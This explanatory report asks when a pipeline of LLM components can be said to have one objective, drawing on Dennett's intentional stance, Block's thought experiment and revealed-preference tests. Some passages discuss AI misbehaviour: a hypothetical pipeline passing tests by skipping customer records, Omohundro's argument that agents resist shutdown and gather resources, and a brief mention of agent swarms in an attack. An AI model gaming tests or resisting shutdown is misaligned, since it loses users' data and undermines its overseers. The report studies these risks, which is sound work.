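# Ascribing a Single Objective to an AI System Made of Several Components

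## What does it mean to give a pipeline of AI components one objective?

Many AI systems divide a task among several parts. One part plans the work, another carries out the plan, another checks the result, and an ordinary computer program passes text between them. Each part is usually a call to a large language model, a neural network that developers have trained on large amounts of text and that replies to whatever text it receives. Whether a call acts as a planner or a checker depends mostly on its prompt, the written instructions sent with each request. All the calls may use the same network.

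People still tend to describe such a system as a single agent, saying that it is trying to fix a bug or wants to finish quickly. This sometimes helps predict what the system will do next, but it can also mislead. The goal that seems to belong to the whole system may not match what any component was built to do, or the components may work toward conflicting goals, so that the system as a whole has no stable goal.

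According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), some authors call anything that takes a prompt and returns a response an "agent", while others reserve the word for parts that use tools, make plans or control the order of the work. To avoid that dispute, this report uses "component" for one part of a system with its own role and instructions. A pipeline consists of its components and the program that passes messages between them and determines when to stop.

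### One loop of a maintenance pipeline

Suppose a pipeline maintains a company's software. The nightly import of customer records crashes, so the operator, the person who runs the pipeline, asks it to make the import work again without breaking anything else.

The program sends this request and the relevant source files to the planner. The planner replies that the crash comes from records dated 29 February, which the date-reading code rejects, and proposes correcting the leap-year rule. The executor turns the plan into a patch, a list of lines to change. The program applies the patch to a copy of the code and runs the company's existing tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the expected results. It then sends the request, the patch and the test results to the critic. If the critic accepts the patch, the program installs it and stops. Otherwise, the program sends the critic's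 reasons to the planner and starts a new round. After three rejections, the program stops, leaves the software unchanged and reports failure.

Real systems look much like this. *AgentForge* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for repairing software with a planner, a coder, a tester, a debugger and a critic, all of them calls to the same base model with different prompts. The debugger gets three attempts by default, and the critic ends the run with a pass or fail. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) describes a similar but smaller pattern, in which one model call generates a response and another evaluates it in a loop.

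The components often keep no memory between rounds. In the code-review system of *Adversarial Review* (2026), every reviewer and critic starts afresh each time and needs the full context again. In round two, the executor has only the information about round one that the program passes to it, so those messages have to convey any purpose that lasts longer than one call.

### Where an objective might sit

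The maintenance pipeline's objective could be inferred from at least four things: the operator's request, the components' prompts, the underlying model's training, and the stopping rule. These usually imply the same objective, so the question of which one to use seldom comes up, but a single awkward case can make them imply different ones.

Suppose one of the company's tests mistakenly requires the date-reading code to refuse 29 February in every year. The correct patch now makes that test fail. The operator would still want the patch, since it would make the import work, but the critic is prompted to reject any patch that makes an existing test fail, so it sends the patch back. Suppose also that the model's developer trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes a network more likely to produce the kinds of output that scored well, and that the score came from passing tests. That training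 favors a patch that makes the import skip every record whose date the code refuses. This patch stops the crash and passes every test, but it loses some customers' records. The stopping rule doesn't distinguish between the two patches. If the executor writes the correct patch three times, the pipeline reports failure and the import keeps crashing, but if it writes the skipping patch in round two, the critic may well accept it.

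Builders of pipelines have run into milder versions of this. During the development of *ExecuGraph* (2026), a system for writing server software, a confidently wrong reviewer suppressed correct code. Its job was to stop bad code, but in doing that job it worked against the request. The designers made its reviews advisory and let an evaluator that runs tests decide what to accept.

The controlling program can matter just as much. In the experiment in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), the program treats an empty or unreadable review as an acceptance. This rule decides some of the outcomes, even though people wouldn't normally call it an objective. Limits on the number of rounds also have their own purpose. In *Building effective agents*, Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that developers include them "to maintain control".

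For training, the clearest example is Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that can act as an orchestrator, a component that creates and directs other components. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the score used in its training as r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish. The terms are for performance, working in parallel and finishing, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The score therefore includes things a user may not have asked for, such as parallel work when the request is only for a market survey. Moonshot AI reports changing both weights gradually during training, so it is hard to tell from the formula alone how much the extra terms still affect the finished model's behavior.

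### The objective one reads and the objective one infers

An instructed objective is what the operator told the system, or a component, to achieve. Anyone with access to the prompts can read it. An attributed objective is one that an observer ascribes to the system to explain and predict its behavior, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. The attributed objective is a hypothesis and can be wrong.

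Instructions are poor evidence of a pipeline's objective when components fail to follow them. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarizes, sorts 1,642 records of runs from seven software frameworks into 14 kinds of failure. The kinds that *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists include a component acting outside its role, a component failing to notice that the task is complete, and a checker approving erroneous output. In such runs, an observer who predicted behavior from the prompts would have been wrong.

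Instructions can also leave too much open. The reviewer in *Adversarial Review* has to assess clarity, consistency, feasibility, architecture, best practices, correctness, security and testability, but the list doesn't specify how to weigh these eight criteria against each other. If a patch makes the code safer but harder to read, the list doesn't determine the verdict. The reviewer will still give one, and an attributed objective has to predict it.

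Stating such a hypothesis exactly requires a few terms. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives a system's action in each situation, such as which patch it writes for a given crash report and set of files. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the system chooses as if to maximize that number. For example, it might assign 10 to "import repaired", 2 to "records skipped" and 0 to "software unchanged". A reward function instead assigns numbers to states or steps along the way, and the system acts as if to maximize their sum over time.

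Kumar and colleagues define their pipeline's task with a reward r, which is 1 if every test that failed because of the bug now passes and no test that used to pass now fails, and 0 otherwise. The best policy maximizes the expected sum of r over a horizon of three retries, and it belongs to the pipeline as a whole. No component uses r directly. The debugging loop ends when the code passes tests that the tester component wrote for that run, and the run ends with the critic's verdict. In their algorithm, code that still fails the tester's tests after the last retry goes to the critic, which can approve it. The pipeline therefore has three measures of success, which can give different results. The formal objective describes what the designers built the pipeline to do, but whether it also predicts what the pipeline does is an empirical question.

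To settle this, the observer needs held-out situations, which are situations not used to infer the objective and kept for testing its predictions. For example, an observer might infer an objective from two hundred runs in which the company's tests were all correct, then check whether that objective predicts the patches in runs where a test is wrong. This check is needed because an observer can always tailor an objective to fit behavior already seen.

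### How the attribution can fail

Sometimes no objective fits a pipeline's choices. Suppose the pipeline is offered patches two at a time and picks the short patch over the well-tested one, the well-tested one over the fast one, and the fast one over the short one. If each patch has a fixed score, the pipeline can't have picked the higher-scoring patch all three times.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) simulated something close to this failure in a group. They modeled five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who vote on how much their country pollutes. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels as if each country were one agent with one utility function. When the median vote decided, the average error was 0.142, compared with 1.248 for a baseline that assumed nothing had changed. When a randomly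 drawn citizen decided, the error was 5.077 and the baseline's was 4.645, so treating each country as an agent predicted pollution worse than ignoring the change. This does not show that the countries had no objective, because the simulation allowed them only one family of utility functions, and some of the error must come from the random draw itself.

Several objectives may also fit a pipeline's observed behavior but predict different behavior in new cases. As long as the company's tests are correct, "repair the fault" and "pass the tests" predict the same patches from the maintenance pipeline, but they predict different patches when the mistaken leap-year test is involved. In the extreme case, a utility function that gives every outcome the same number fits any behavior. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that attributing such a function to a system makes no false predictions only because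 it makes no substantive ones.

The answer can also depend on what one counts as part of the system. The executor alone may seem to seek the critic's approval, while the executor and critic together may seem to aim at producing code with no failing tests. If the system also includes the engineer who rewrites the prompts after every bad week, the best description of its objective may be "keep the import working".

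Jørgensen and colleagues analyze a clear example, the actor-critic method in reinforcement learning. The critic is a function q that predicts the reward y = q(a) of each possible action a, and its objective is to make the error between y and the true reward r small. The actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither part has the objective of maximizing r. Yet they prove, for a single decision, that a simpler model with one agent maximizing r is a faithful summary of the pair, meaning that any permitted change to the two-part model and the corresponding change to the simpler one give the same probabilities for what happens. The proof relies on the critic adjusting its predictions to the true reward. The critic in the maintenance pipeline has a fixed prompt and gets no feedback on whether last night's import ran, so the result does not automatically apply to it.

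### Why it matters whether a pipeline is one agent

The best-known arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous start from a single agent with a single utility function. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and will protect those functions from modification. The talk version, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the steps of the argument. An agent whose choices do not maximize the expected value of some utility function can lose resources for nothing. For example, a traveler who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles. A system able to modify itself would remove such weaknesses. Once it has a definite utility function, it has reasons to acquire resources and to resist being switched off. This holds even for a robot that values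 only chess, because it cannot win games while it is off.

Each step assumes that there is one system with a utility function. In the maintenance pipeline, it is unclear what would resist the three-round limit. The executor's prompt concerns only the current patch, and the counter is part of a program that has no preferences. Omohundro noticed this complication. He remarked that irrationality in a whole often comes from a conflict between two or more parts that are each rational, but he treated it as something that self-improvement would resolve.

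The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has raised a further objection, restated in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that any behavior maximizes some utility function, even that of a creature that only twitches. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds the case of an "agent" that does nothing at all. The existence of a utility function therefore can't, by itself, support a prediction that the pipeline will resist or gather resources. A function that keeps predicting the pipeline's behavior in held-out situations could support one, particularly if the round limit gets in the way of the goal in some of those situations. Training that scores results may well push systems toward behavior that such a function would predict, so the argument is missing a premise, but it remains open whether someone can supply it.

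Assessing the components only separately also carries a risk. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues that a system can be highly agentic as a whole even if some of its components are not. In the actor-critic example, under a standard test for incentives, neither the actor nor the critic has a reason to manipulate its surroundings, but the pair does when modeled as one agent. An auditor who read a pipeline's prompts one by one and found each harmless could miss an incentive that only the whole pipeline has.

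### From fixed roles to agents that organize themselves

The maintenance pipeline follows an older but still widely used design in which people set the roles and the order of work in advance. *Advancing Agentic Systems* (Gabriel, Ahmad and Jeyakumar, 2024) generated a new list of subtasks for each query but kept a fixed architecture of orchestrator, delegator, agents, tools and executor. *AgentMesh* (2025) ran a planner, coder, debugger and reviewer in a fixed sequence. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a slide from OpenAI's 2025 developer conference as similarly full of strict architecture and formal hierarchy.

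By 2026 developers had begun to train how components divide work among themselves. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 on January 27, 2026, with a feature that Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* describes as needing no predefined roles. The April version coordinates up to 300 components at once. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) measured how training changes the division of labor in making an iron pickaxe. Before reinforcement learning, the Logger component took about 80% of the turns at step 120 and the Miner about 10%. Afterwards, the shares were about 45% and 40%. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has explained that the company now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other, and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Such agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

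This removes some of the information an observer could use to ascribe an objective. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator writes each new component's instruction and picks its context, tools and model, so a component's instructed objective may come from another component, and possibly no human has read it. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm partly by the fact that its set of components is not fixed before the run, so the system's boundary can shift while it is working. With less to read in advance, an observer has to rely more on the objective they infer from behavior.

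## When is it justified to describe a system as pursuing a goal?

An observer who infers a pipeline's objective from its behavior needs to know when that inference is justified. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, based the answer on prediction and used a chess-playing computer as his example. An opponent who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's next move from its physical state and the laws of nature. An opponent who takes the design stance predicts the move from the program, assuming that every part of the machine works as designed. An opponent who takes the intentional stance works out the best move for a player who wants checkmate and knows where the pieces stand, and predicts that the computer will make it. The best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so Dennett thought a human player's best hope was to treat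 the machine much like an intelligent opponent.

### Three ways to predict one pipeline

Taking the physical stance toward the maintenance pipeline would mean calculating its behavior from the electrical state of every chip that runs the model. Nobody can do this for even one reply, but the physical stance is still the right one for breakdowns. If the data center has lost power, there will be no patch tonight. The other two stances can't predict that because both assume the system is working.

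An observer who takes the design stance divides the system into functional parts and assumes that each performs its task. Dennett mentions strategy-generators and consequence-testers as possible parts of a chess computer, and these resemble a planner and a critic. The design stance makes the controlling program easy to predict with almost complete certainty, because anyone who reads the code knows what it will do after the third rejection. The stance is much less useful for predicting the model calls. The executor's function is to turn a plan into a patch, but that doesn't determine which lines it will write. An engineer could find out by running the model on the same input, but this takes as much computation as the original call, and if the model picks its words partly at random, the second patch may differ from the first.

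In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) sets out the intentional stance in four steps. First, the observer decides to treat the pipeline as a rational agent. Second, the observer works out which beliefs it ought to have, by default all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. Here these include that the import crashed and that the date-reading code rejects 29 February. Third, the observer works out which desires it ought to have, such as getting the import to work and, as a means to that, making the code accept the date. Finally, the observer predicts from these beliefs and desires that the pipeline will change the leap-year rule and leave the billing code alone.

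This prediction takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of the model. It rules out most of the patches the executor could write, though it doesn't give the text of the patch. Dennett makes the same point about chess, where perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit.

Assigning beliefs is harder for a pipeline than for a person. Suppose the test log shows that the import also fails on empty postal codes, but the program saves the log and sends the components only the number of failed tests. It is unclear whether the pipeline "believes" that postal codes are a problem. Dennett describes a similar case, in which an Arabian sheik owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but can't read English. The sheik possesses the information in one sense, but not in the sense that helps predict his behavior. By that standard the pipeline lacks the belief, and the observer should expect it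 not to fix the postal-code fault. But to judge this correctly, the observer has to know which component receives which messages, and that knowledge comes from the design stance.

### The lectern that wants to stay put

For Dennett, a correct prediction doesn't justify the intentional stance if the stance adds no predictive power. Without this requirement, the stance might seem to apply to everything, including the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. But everyone already knew that the lectern wouldn't move, and Dennett chose the belief and desire to fit.

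After watching a pipeline for two hundred runs, an observer can make the mistake of saying "it wants to produce exactly the patches it has produced." That description fits every run so far but predicts nothing about the next one. "It wants to make the import work" does predict something about the next run, so it gains some support if the prediction is correct.

If the lectern fails the test only because people have an easier way to predict it, then whether something has goals may depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this objection by imagining Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics alone. Dennett replies that these Martians would still miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they could predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone without seeing that countless other movements would have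 placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. An observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

Similarly, an engineer who reruns the executor with the same random numbers may get the exact text of the patch. The attributed objective lets the engineer work out which other texts would also have repaired the import, which the rerun doesn't show.

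### How many errors an attribution can survive

Any real pipeline will sometimes act against the objective an observer attributes to it. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses data compression to deal with such errors. He had a program print six pictures of 900 dots each, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, and add a different amount of random noise to each picture. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. One can also send the alternating rule and a list of the dots that break it. Dennett defines a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

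Describing the dots as stripes with exceptions saves fewer bits as the noise grows. If noise flips a share p of the 900 dots at random, listing the exceptions takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For p = 0.25 this is about 730 bits, so the description is still almost a fifth shorter than a list of every dot. For p = 0.5 it is 900 bits, so the description is no shorter. An objective attributed to a pipeline can still be useful at a higher error rate than this, because a dot has only two possible colors and a patch could contain almost anything. For example, an objective that correctly predicted which function the pipeline would change in half of its runs would be very informative.

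Someone who has found a real pattern can use it to bet on what comes next. Dennett imagines two bettors, Jones and Brown. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and is wrong about 5% of the time. Both can get rich, and Jones may do better because his method is quicker, which lets him place more bets. For the maintenance pipeline, Jones might predict that it repairs what the operator reports. Brown might add that if the correct repair makes an existing test fail, the pipeline looks for a patch that passes. Which description is better depends on how much harm a wrong prediction would do.

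The most extreme example in *Real Patterns* of how the intentional stance reduces the work of prediction uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, one can build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. To predict its next move cell by cell, an observer would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who takes the intentional stance only has to look for a good chess move.

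Dennett accepts that two interpretations can both describe real patterns and still disagree. For example, Brown and Jones might agree on most of what Ella will do but disagree on whether she will kill herself. Over many disagreements, each may sometimes be right, with no pattern that would help either of them improve. If so, Dennett argues, no deeper fact determines which of them has described her real beliefs. But he thinks evidence can refute an interpretation, for instance when its defender has to invent ever stranger stories to explain away its failures.

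"Repair the fault" and "pass the tests" could be related in this way. When a test is wrong, the pipeline might install the correct patch on some nights and the patch that skips records on others, for no discernible reason. Held-out runs would be useful for measuring how often each objective fails, but they wouldn't show that either is the pipeline's true objective.

### Whether the inside matters

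So far, how a system produces its behavior has not mattered. The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that it does matter, at least for intelligence. He asks the reader to imagine every conversation that people could type in an hour, a huge but finite number. A team of programmers picks out all those in which one party always replies sensibly and stores them in a machine. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the user's next sentence, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, prints the fourth sentence from one of them, and so on.

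The machine would give sensible replies for an hour, whatever the user typed. Yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation while only one was intelligent. His view still allows Martians to be intelligent, even if their minds work quite differently from ours, because it rules out only certain kinds of internal process.

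Block's argument is about intelligence, which he takes to mean having thought or reason, but it is also a problem for a purely predictive account of goals. Block's machine would seem to want whatever Aunt Bertha wants. Dennett holds that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance, so he seems to have to credit the machine with her beliefs and desires.

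A defender of Dennett could reply that nobody could build such a machine. Block considers an estimate on which about 10¹⁵ twenty-word sentences are both grammatical and meaningful. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Dennett argues more generally that even a small increase in what a system can handle tends to multiply the internal complexity it needs, so a finite brain that copes with so many situations must have some compact and extendable way of representing them. Although his definition of a believer mentions only behavior, he argues that in practice it severely constrains a believer's internal structure.

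Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. He also considers a revised definition that requires intelligent systems to avoid an exponential explosion of search, and points out that this definition already includes a condition on internal processing. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its internal processes, shows that it isn't intelligent. Block seems right that the size of the table doesn't settle a question about concepts. The disagreement matters less for systems that people can build, since on either view an observer should expect a system that handles countless new situations to contain more than a table.

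A small version of Block's machine is easy to build, however. Suppose the company stores every request with the patch the pipeline wrote for it, then replaces the pipeline with a program that returns the stored patch when a request is repeated. On these old requests, "repair the fault" predicts the replacement's behavior as well as it predicted the original's. On a new request about time zones, the original would probably attempt a repair, while the replacement would return nothing. Testing on held-out situations will expose any table that doesn't cover them, but Block's machine covers its whole hour, so testing wouldn't expose it until the hour was over. Even someone who cares only about prediction therefore has a reason to look inside a system, because its internal workings determine how far the pattern extends.

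Dennett treats the difference between simple and rich systems as a matter of degree. A thermostat could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different devices, so there is little reason to say that its beliefs are about heat. If it could also see people shivering and choose a fuel supplier, it would suit far fewer other jobs, so there would be more reason to say this. In the maintenance pipeline, the counter that stops the run after three rejections could stop any loop, so it is a poor candidate for having an objective about customer records. The executor, which reads source code and plans, is a better one.

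### A team of components as one agent

A pipeline and its components can both be described as having beliefs and desires without contradiction. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett proposed explaining an intelligent agent as a team of simpler agents, each made up of still simpler ones, down to members whose jobs are so trivial that a machine can do them. On this view, the whole can have a goal that none of its members has.

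The philosopher Jerry Fodor expected the pattern of someone's beliefs to reappear as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett thinks that this may be true but needn't be, and he illustrates the alternative with a second way of producing his stripes. Starting with blurred bands of dots, a program repeatedly picks a random column of three neighboring dots and gives all three the color that most of them have. After many repetitions the bands have fairly sharp edges, although no instruction specifies where an edge should be. Similarly, not finding the pipeline's objective in its components' prompts doesn't show that the pipeline has none.

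The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set stricter terms in their book *Group Agency* (2011). In their account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and a capacity to act on both when the world doesn't match the specification. They also expect it to meet some standards of rationality, at least under normal conditions. Its representations should track the facts and be consistent with each other, and its actions should follow from its representations and aims. A person, a simple robot or a well-organized committee can meet these requirements.

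During an ordinary run, the planner, executor and critic together meet these conditions modestly. The plan and the test results represent the state of the code, and the operator's request specifies how it should be, as long as the program passes the request along in every round. If the critic finds that a patch falls short, the loop tries again. But this stops when the run ends. If the import crashes again the next night, the pipeline does nothing until someone sends a new request, whereas a thermostat switches the boiler back on when the room cools.

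The mistaken leap-year test is a harder case because the planner treats 29 February as a valid date, the critic defends a test that rejects it, and no step in the loop resolves the conflict. A committee that decides connected questions by majority vote can likewise contradict itself even when every member is consistent, a problem central to List and Pettit's work. Letting the planner challenge a test, and requiring the critic to reconsider it, would bring the pipeline closer to being an agent without changing the model.

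### A mathematical version of the intentional stance

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, formally define what it means for behavior to fit a goal. They describe a system by its policy π. At each step the system receives an input from a set S and produces an action from a set A, possibly at random. They imagine an environment ε that receives the actions and returns the inputs, along with a signal, either ⊤ for success or ⊥ for no success, that the system can't observe. This "teleo-environment" represents both what the system believes about the world and what it is trying to achieve.

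A policy π is optimal for ε if no other policy π′ makes success more likely:

P(⊤ occurs at least once | π, ε) ≥ P(⊤ occurs at least once | π′, ε) for every π′.

If π is optimal for ε, an observer can consistently attribute ε to the system. For the maintenance pipeline, A could contain the patches it might install, and S could contain the crash reports and test results. A natural ε is a world in which correcting the leap-year rule stops the crash, with ⊤ on the first night the import works. The teleo-environment doesn't have to match the real world, so a pipeline that keeps changing the wrong file could be optimal for a world in which that file causes the crash.

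This definition excludes no system, since McGregor and colleagues show that every system has some such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if success comes whatever the system does, every policy is optimal, just as any behavior fits a constant utility function. One could therefore require a teleo-environment for which the system's policy is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an environment exists if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that it involves no randomness. A policy that chooses at random between two actions can't be the only optimal one, because always taking one of those actions would do equally well. For any deterministic policy, one can imagine an environment in which the system can never succeed once it departs from that policy.

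That world is a mathematical version of the lectern example. If random word choices affect which patches a pipeline writes, no teleo-environment singles out its behavior, but one does once the operator turns the randomness off. Nobody would conclude that changing this setting had given the pipeline a goal.

Their result about how attributed beliefs change over time is more informative. Suppose a pipeline sends out a patch that works with probability 0.9 and gets no feedback. It can now take a step that succeeds only if the patch worked, or one that succeeds only if the patch failed. The goal is to succeed at least once, so the pipeline should take the second step, because it has already reached the goal if the patch worked. An observer who inferred beliefs from this choice alone would think that the pipeline expected the patch to have failed, although the chance of that was only 0.1.

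McGregor and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a policy is optimal for ε, after each step it is optimal for an updated ε. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, except that it also assumes the system hasn't yet succeeded. They call this value-laden filtering. They also show that one can use ordinary Bayesian updating by replacing ε with a version in which success happens at most once. The same behavior therefore supports two accounts of what the system believes.

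The theorem doesn't cover every system with limited memory. In the absent-minded driver problem, a puzzle about someone who can't remember earlier decisions, the best policy is to choose at random, and no attribution that updates by value-laden filtering fits that policy. A pipeline whose components don't remember the previous round might have the same problem, depending on what the program passes along.

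The framework determines which attributions are consistent but doesn't rank them, so it can't yet explain why the intentional stance is more useful for a chess computer than for a lectern. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits on what a system can remember and compute explain the difference. They also consider only one system in one environment, and leave several interacting systems to future work. An observer could describe the planner, executor and critic as a single policy, or as three policies, each with the other two as part of its environment, and the definition doesn't favor either description.

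## Do the system's choices fit any single utility function?

Every system pursues some goal under McGregor and colleagues' definition, so the definition can't identify a pipeline that has none. Economists have a test that a system can fail. It relies on revealed preferences, which are inferred from what someone chooses when other options were available.

Paul Samuelson started this approach in 1938. Economists had been explaining purchases by utility functions they couldn't measure, and he looked for a condition on the purchases alone. His weak axiom requires that a shopper who buys basket A when she could afford basket B doesn't buy B on another day when she could afford A. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Houthakker extended the condition to chains of purchases in 1950, Afriat proved in 1967 which finite sets of purchases fit a utility function, and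 Varian set out practical testing methods in 1982.

### Afriat's theorem

Suppose the operator gives the maintenance pipeline a fixed number of credits each week, and the pipeline decides how many features and sets of tests to add to the software. A bundle such as (1, 2) means one feature and two sets of tests. In week t, the prices are p_t and the pipeline buys the bundle x_t. At those prices, any bundle x costs p_t · x, the sum of each quantity times its price.

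The pipeline directly reveals a preference for x_t over x_s if it bought x_t when x_s cost no more:

x_t Rᴰ x_s if p_t · x_s ≤ p_t · x_t.

Preferences can also follow from a chain. If the pipeline bought A when it could afford B, and B when it could afford C, its choices rank A at least as high as C. Let x_t R x_s mean that a direct comparison or a chain leads from x_t to x_s. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is then:

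if x_t R x_s, then p_s · x_t ≥ p_s · x_s.

In words, if the choices rank x_t at least as high as x_s, x_t can't have been cheaper than x_s in the week the pipeline bought x_s. Otherwise the pipeline could have bought something at least as good that week and had credits left to buy more.

Afriat's theorem, which Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes as a basis for testing AI systems, states that the purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function U fits them. To fit, U must give each x_t the highest value of all the bundles affordable in week t. Concave means roughly that extra units never become more valuable as the pipeline gets more of them. The theorem also gives a way to check this with a computer, because such a function exists exactly when there are numbers u_t and λ_t > 0 with

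u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t) for all s and t.

Here u_t is the utility of x_t, and λ_t is the utility of an extra credit in week t. The inequality requires that switching from x_t to x_s never gains more utility than the extra cost is worth.

If a pipeline's purchases pass the test, no other test of the same purchases can show that they conflict with maximizing a utility function. But as Andrews points out, many functions may fit them, and these can predict different purchases at new prices.

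### Two purchases that no increasing utility function fits

In the first week a feature costs 1 credit and a set of tests costs 2, so p₁ = (1, 2). The pipeline spends its 5 credits on one feature and two sets of tests, so x₁ = (1, 2). In the second week the prices swap, so p₂ = (2, 1), and it spends its 5 credits on two features and one set of tests, so x₂ = (2, 1). In both weeks it buys more of the more expensive item.

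At the first week's prices, x₂ would have cost only 4 credits. The pipeline could have bought x₂ and spent the last credit on a third feature, but it bought x₁, so any increasing utility function that fits its choices must rank x₁ above x₂. At the second week's prices, x₁ would have cost 4 credits, so by the same reasoning the function must also rank x₂ above x₁. No function can do both, though two components with different but consistent preferences could produce these purchases by taking turns. Afriat's inequalities lead to the same contradiction. They require u₂ − u₁ ≤ −λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −λ₂, which add up to 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂). This is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

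Such choices can cost the pipeline money. If the two sets of prices keep alternating, a trader can buy each bundle in the week it costs 4 credits and sell it to the pipeline in the week the pipeline pays 5.

Afriat's efficiency index, also known as the critical cost efficiency index, measures how far choices are from satisfying GARP. An observer multiplies every budget by a factor e between 0 and 1, and counts x_t as revealed preferred to x_s only if p_t · x_s ≤ e × (p_t · x_t). The index is the largest e at which the choices satisfy GARP. In the example, the other bundle costs 4 in each comparison and the shrunken budget is 5e, so the contradiction remains as long as 5e is more than 4. At e = 0.8, the other bundle costs exactly the shrunken budget, so the two bundles could have equal utility and the index is 0.8.

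So the pipeline's choices fit a utility function if we allow it to waste up to a fifth of its budget. Suppose utility is the number of features times the number of sets of tests. The pipeline gets a utility of 2 each week for 5 credits, and a careful buyer could have got the same for 4. An index of 0.8 is low by human standards. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports averages from 0.81 to 0.99 in earlier experiments with people.

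The index can equal 1 despite a violation when a bundle costs exactly the whole budget. Suppose the pipeline instead buys 5/3 of each good in the second week, which costs 5 credits at either set of prices. Its choices still violate GARP, because (1, 2) would have cost only 4 credits that week. But if the observer shrinks the first week's budget even slightly, the new bundle costs more than that budget and the contradiction disappears, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random from a continuous range avoids such ties with probability one, provided the pipeline always spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on that week's prices and budget.

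### When random choice passes

A pass is weak evidence if a system that chose at random would probably have passed too. The power of a test is the probability that such a system fails it. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces this idea to Becker, who in 1962 imagined consumers choosing at random on their budget lines, and to Bronars, who in 1987 measured how often such consumers would fail the tests.

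To work out the power of the two-week test, suppose the pipeline picks a random point on each week's budget line, with every division of the 5 credits equally likely. The two lines cross where the pipeline buys 5/3 of each good, and a third of each line lies below the other. The choices violate GARP only if both points fall in those thirds, which happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so a random pipeline would pass the test eight times out of nine.

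If the budget lines don't cross, the pipeline can't fail the test. For example, if the operator doubles the budget and leaves prices unchanged, the second week's bundle exceeds the first week's budget, so the two choices can't contradict each other. This problem is common in records of ordinary spending, where budgets often grow faster than relative prices change. *Positively-homogeneous Konus-Divisia indices and their applications to demand analysis and forecasting* (2015) reports Beatty and Crawford's finding that GARP put few restrictions on real consumption data. A pipeline's ordinary logs may have the same problem.

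Adding more budgets that cross makes the test much stronger, partly because violations can then involve longer chains. *It's complicated* (2026) notes that with only two budgets, any violation must be direct. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), an experiment on whether people make related decisions together or one by one, random choices would pass one of the weaker tests 42.7% of the time, but a full test only once or twice in ten million attempts.

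A very simple system can pass even a strong test. A program that always spends half its credits on features and half on tests passes GARP at any prices, because it buys exactly what it would buy if it were maximizing the quantity of features times the quantity of tests. That utility function predicts its purchases perfectly, but so does the equal-split rule, which is easier to use, so an observer gains nothing by taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance.

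### Random outputs and repeated runs

GARP assumes one choice per budget, but a pipeline whose model calls pick words partly at random may buy different bundles at the same prices. Two such bundles don't violate GARP if both use the whole budget, since they might have equal utility, but runs at different prices can contradict each other. Suppose prices differ between two weeks. In the first week, half of the runs buy (1, 2) and half buy (3, 1). In the second, half buy (2, 1) and half buy (1, 3). An observer who picks one run at random from each week has a one-in-four chance of getting the contradictory pair (1, 2) and (2, 1).

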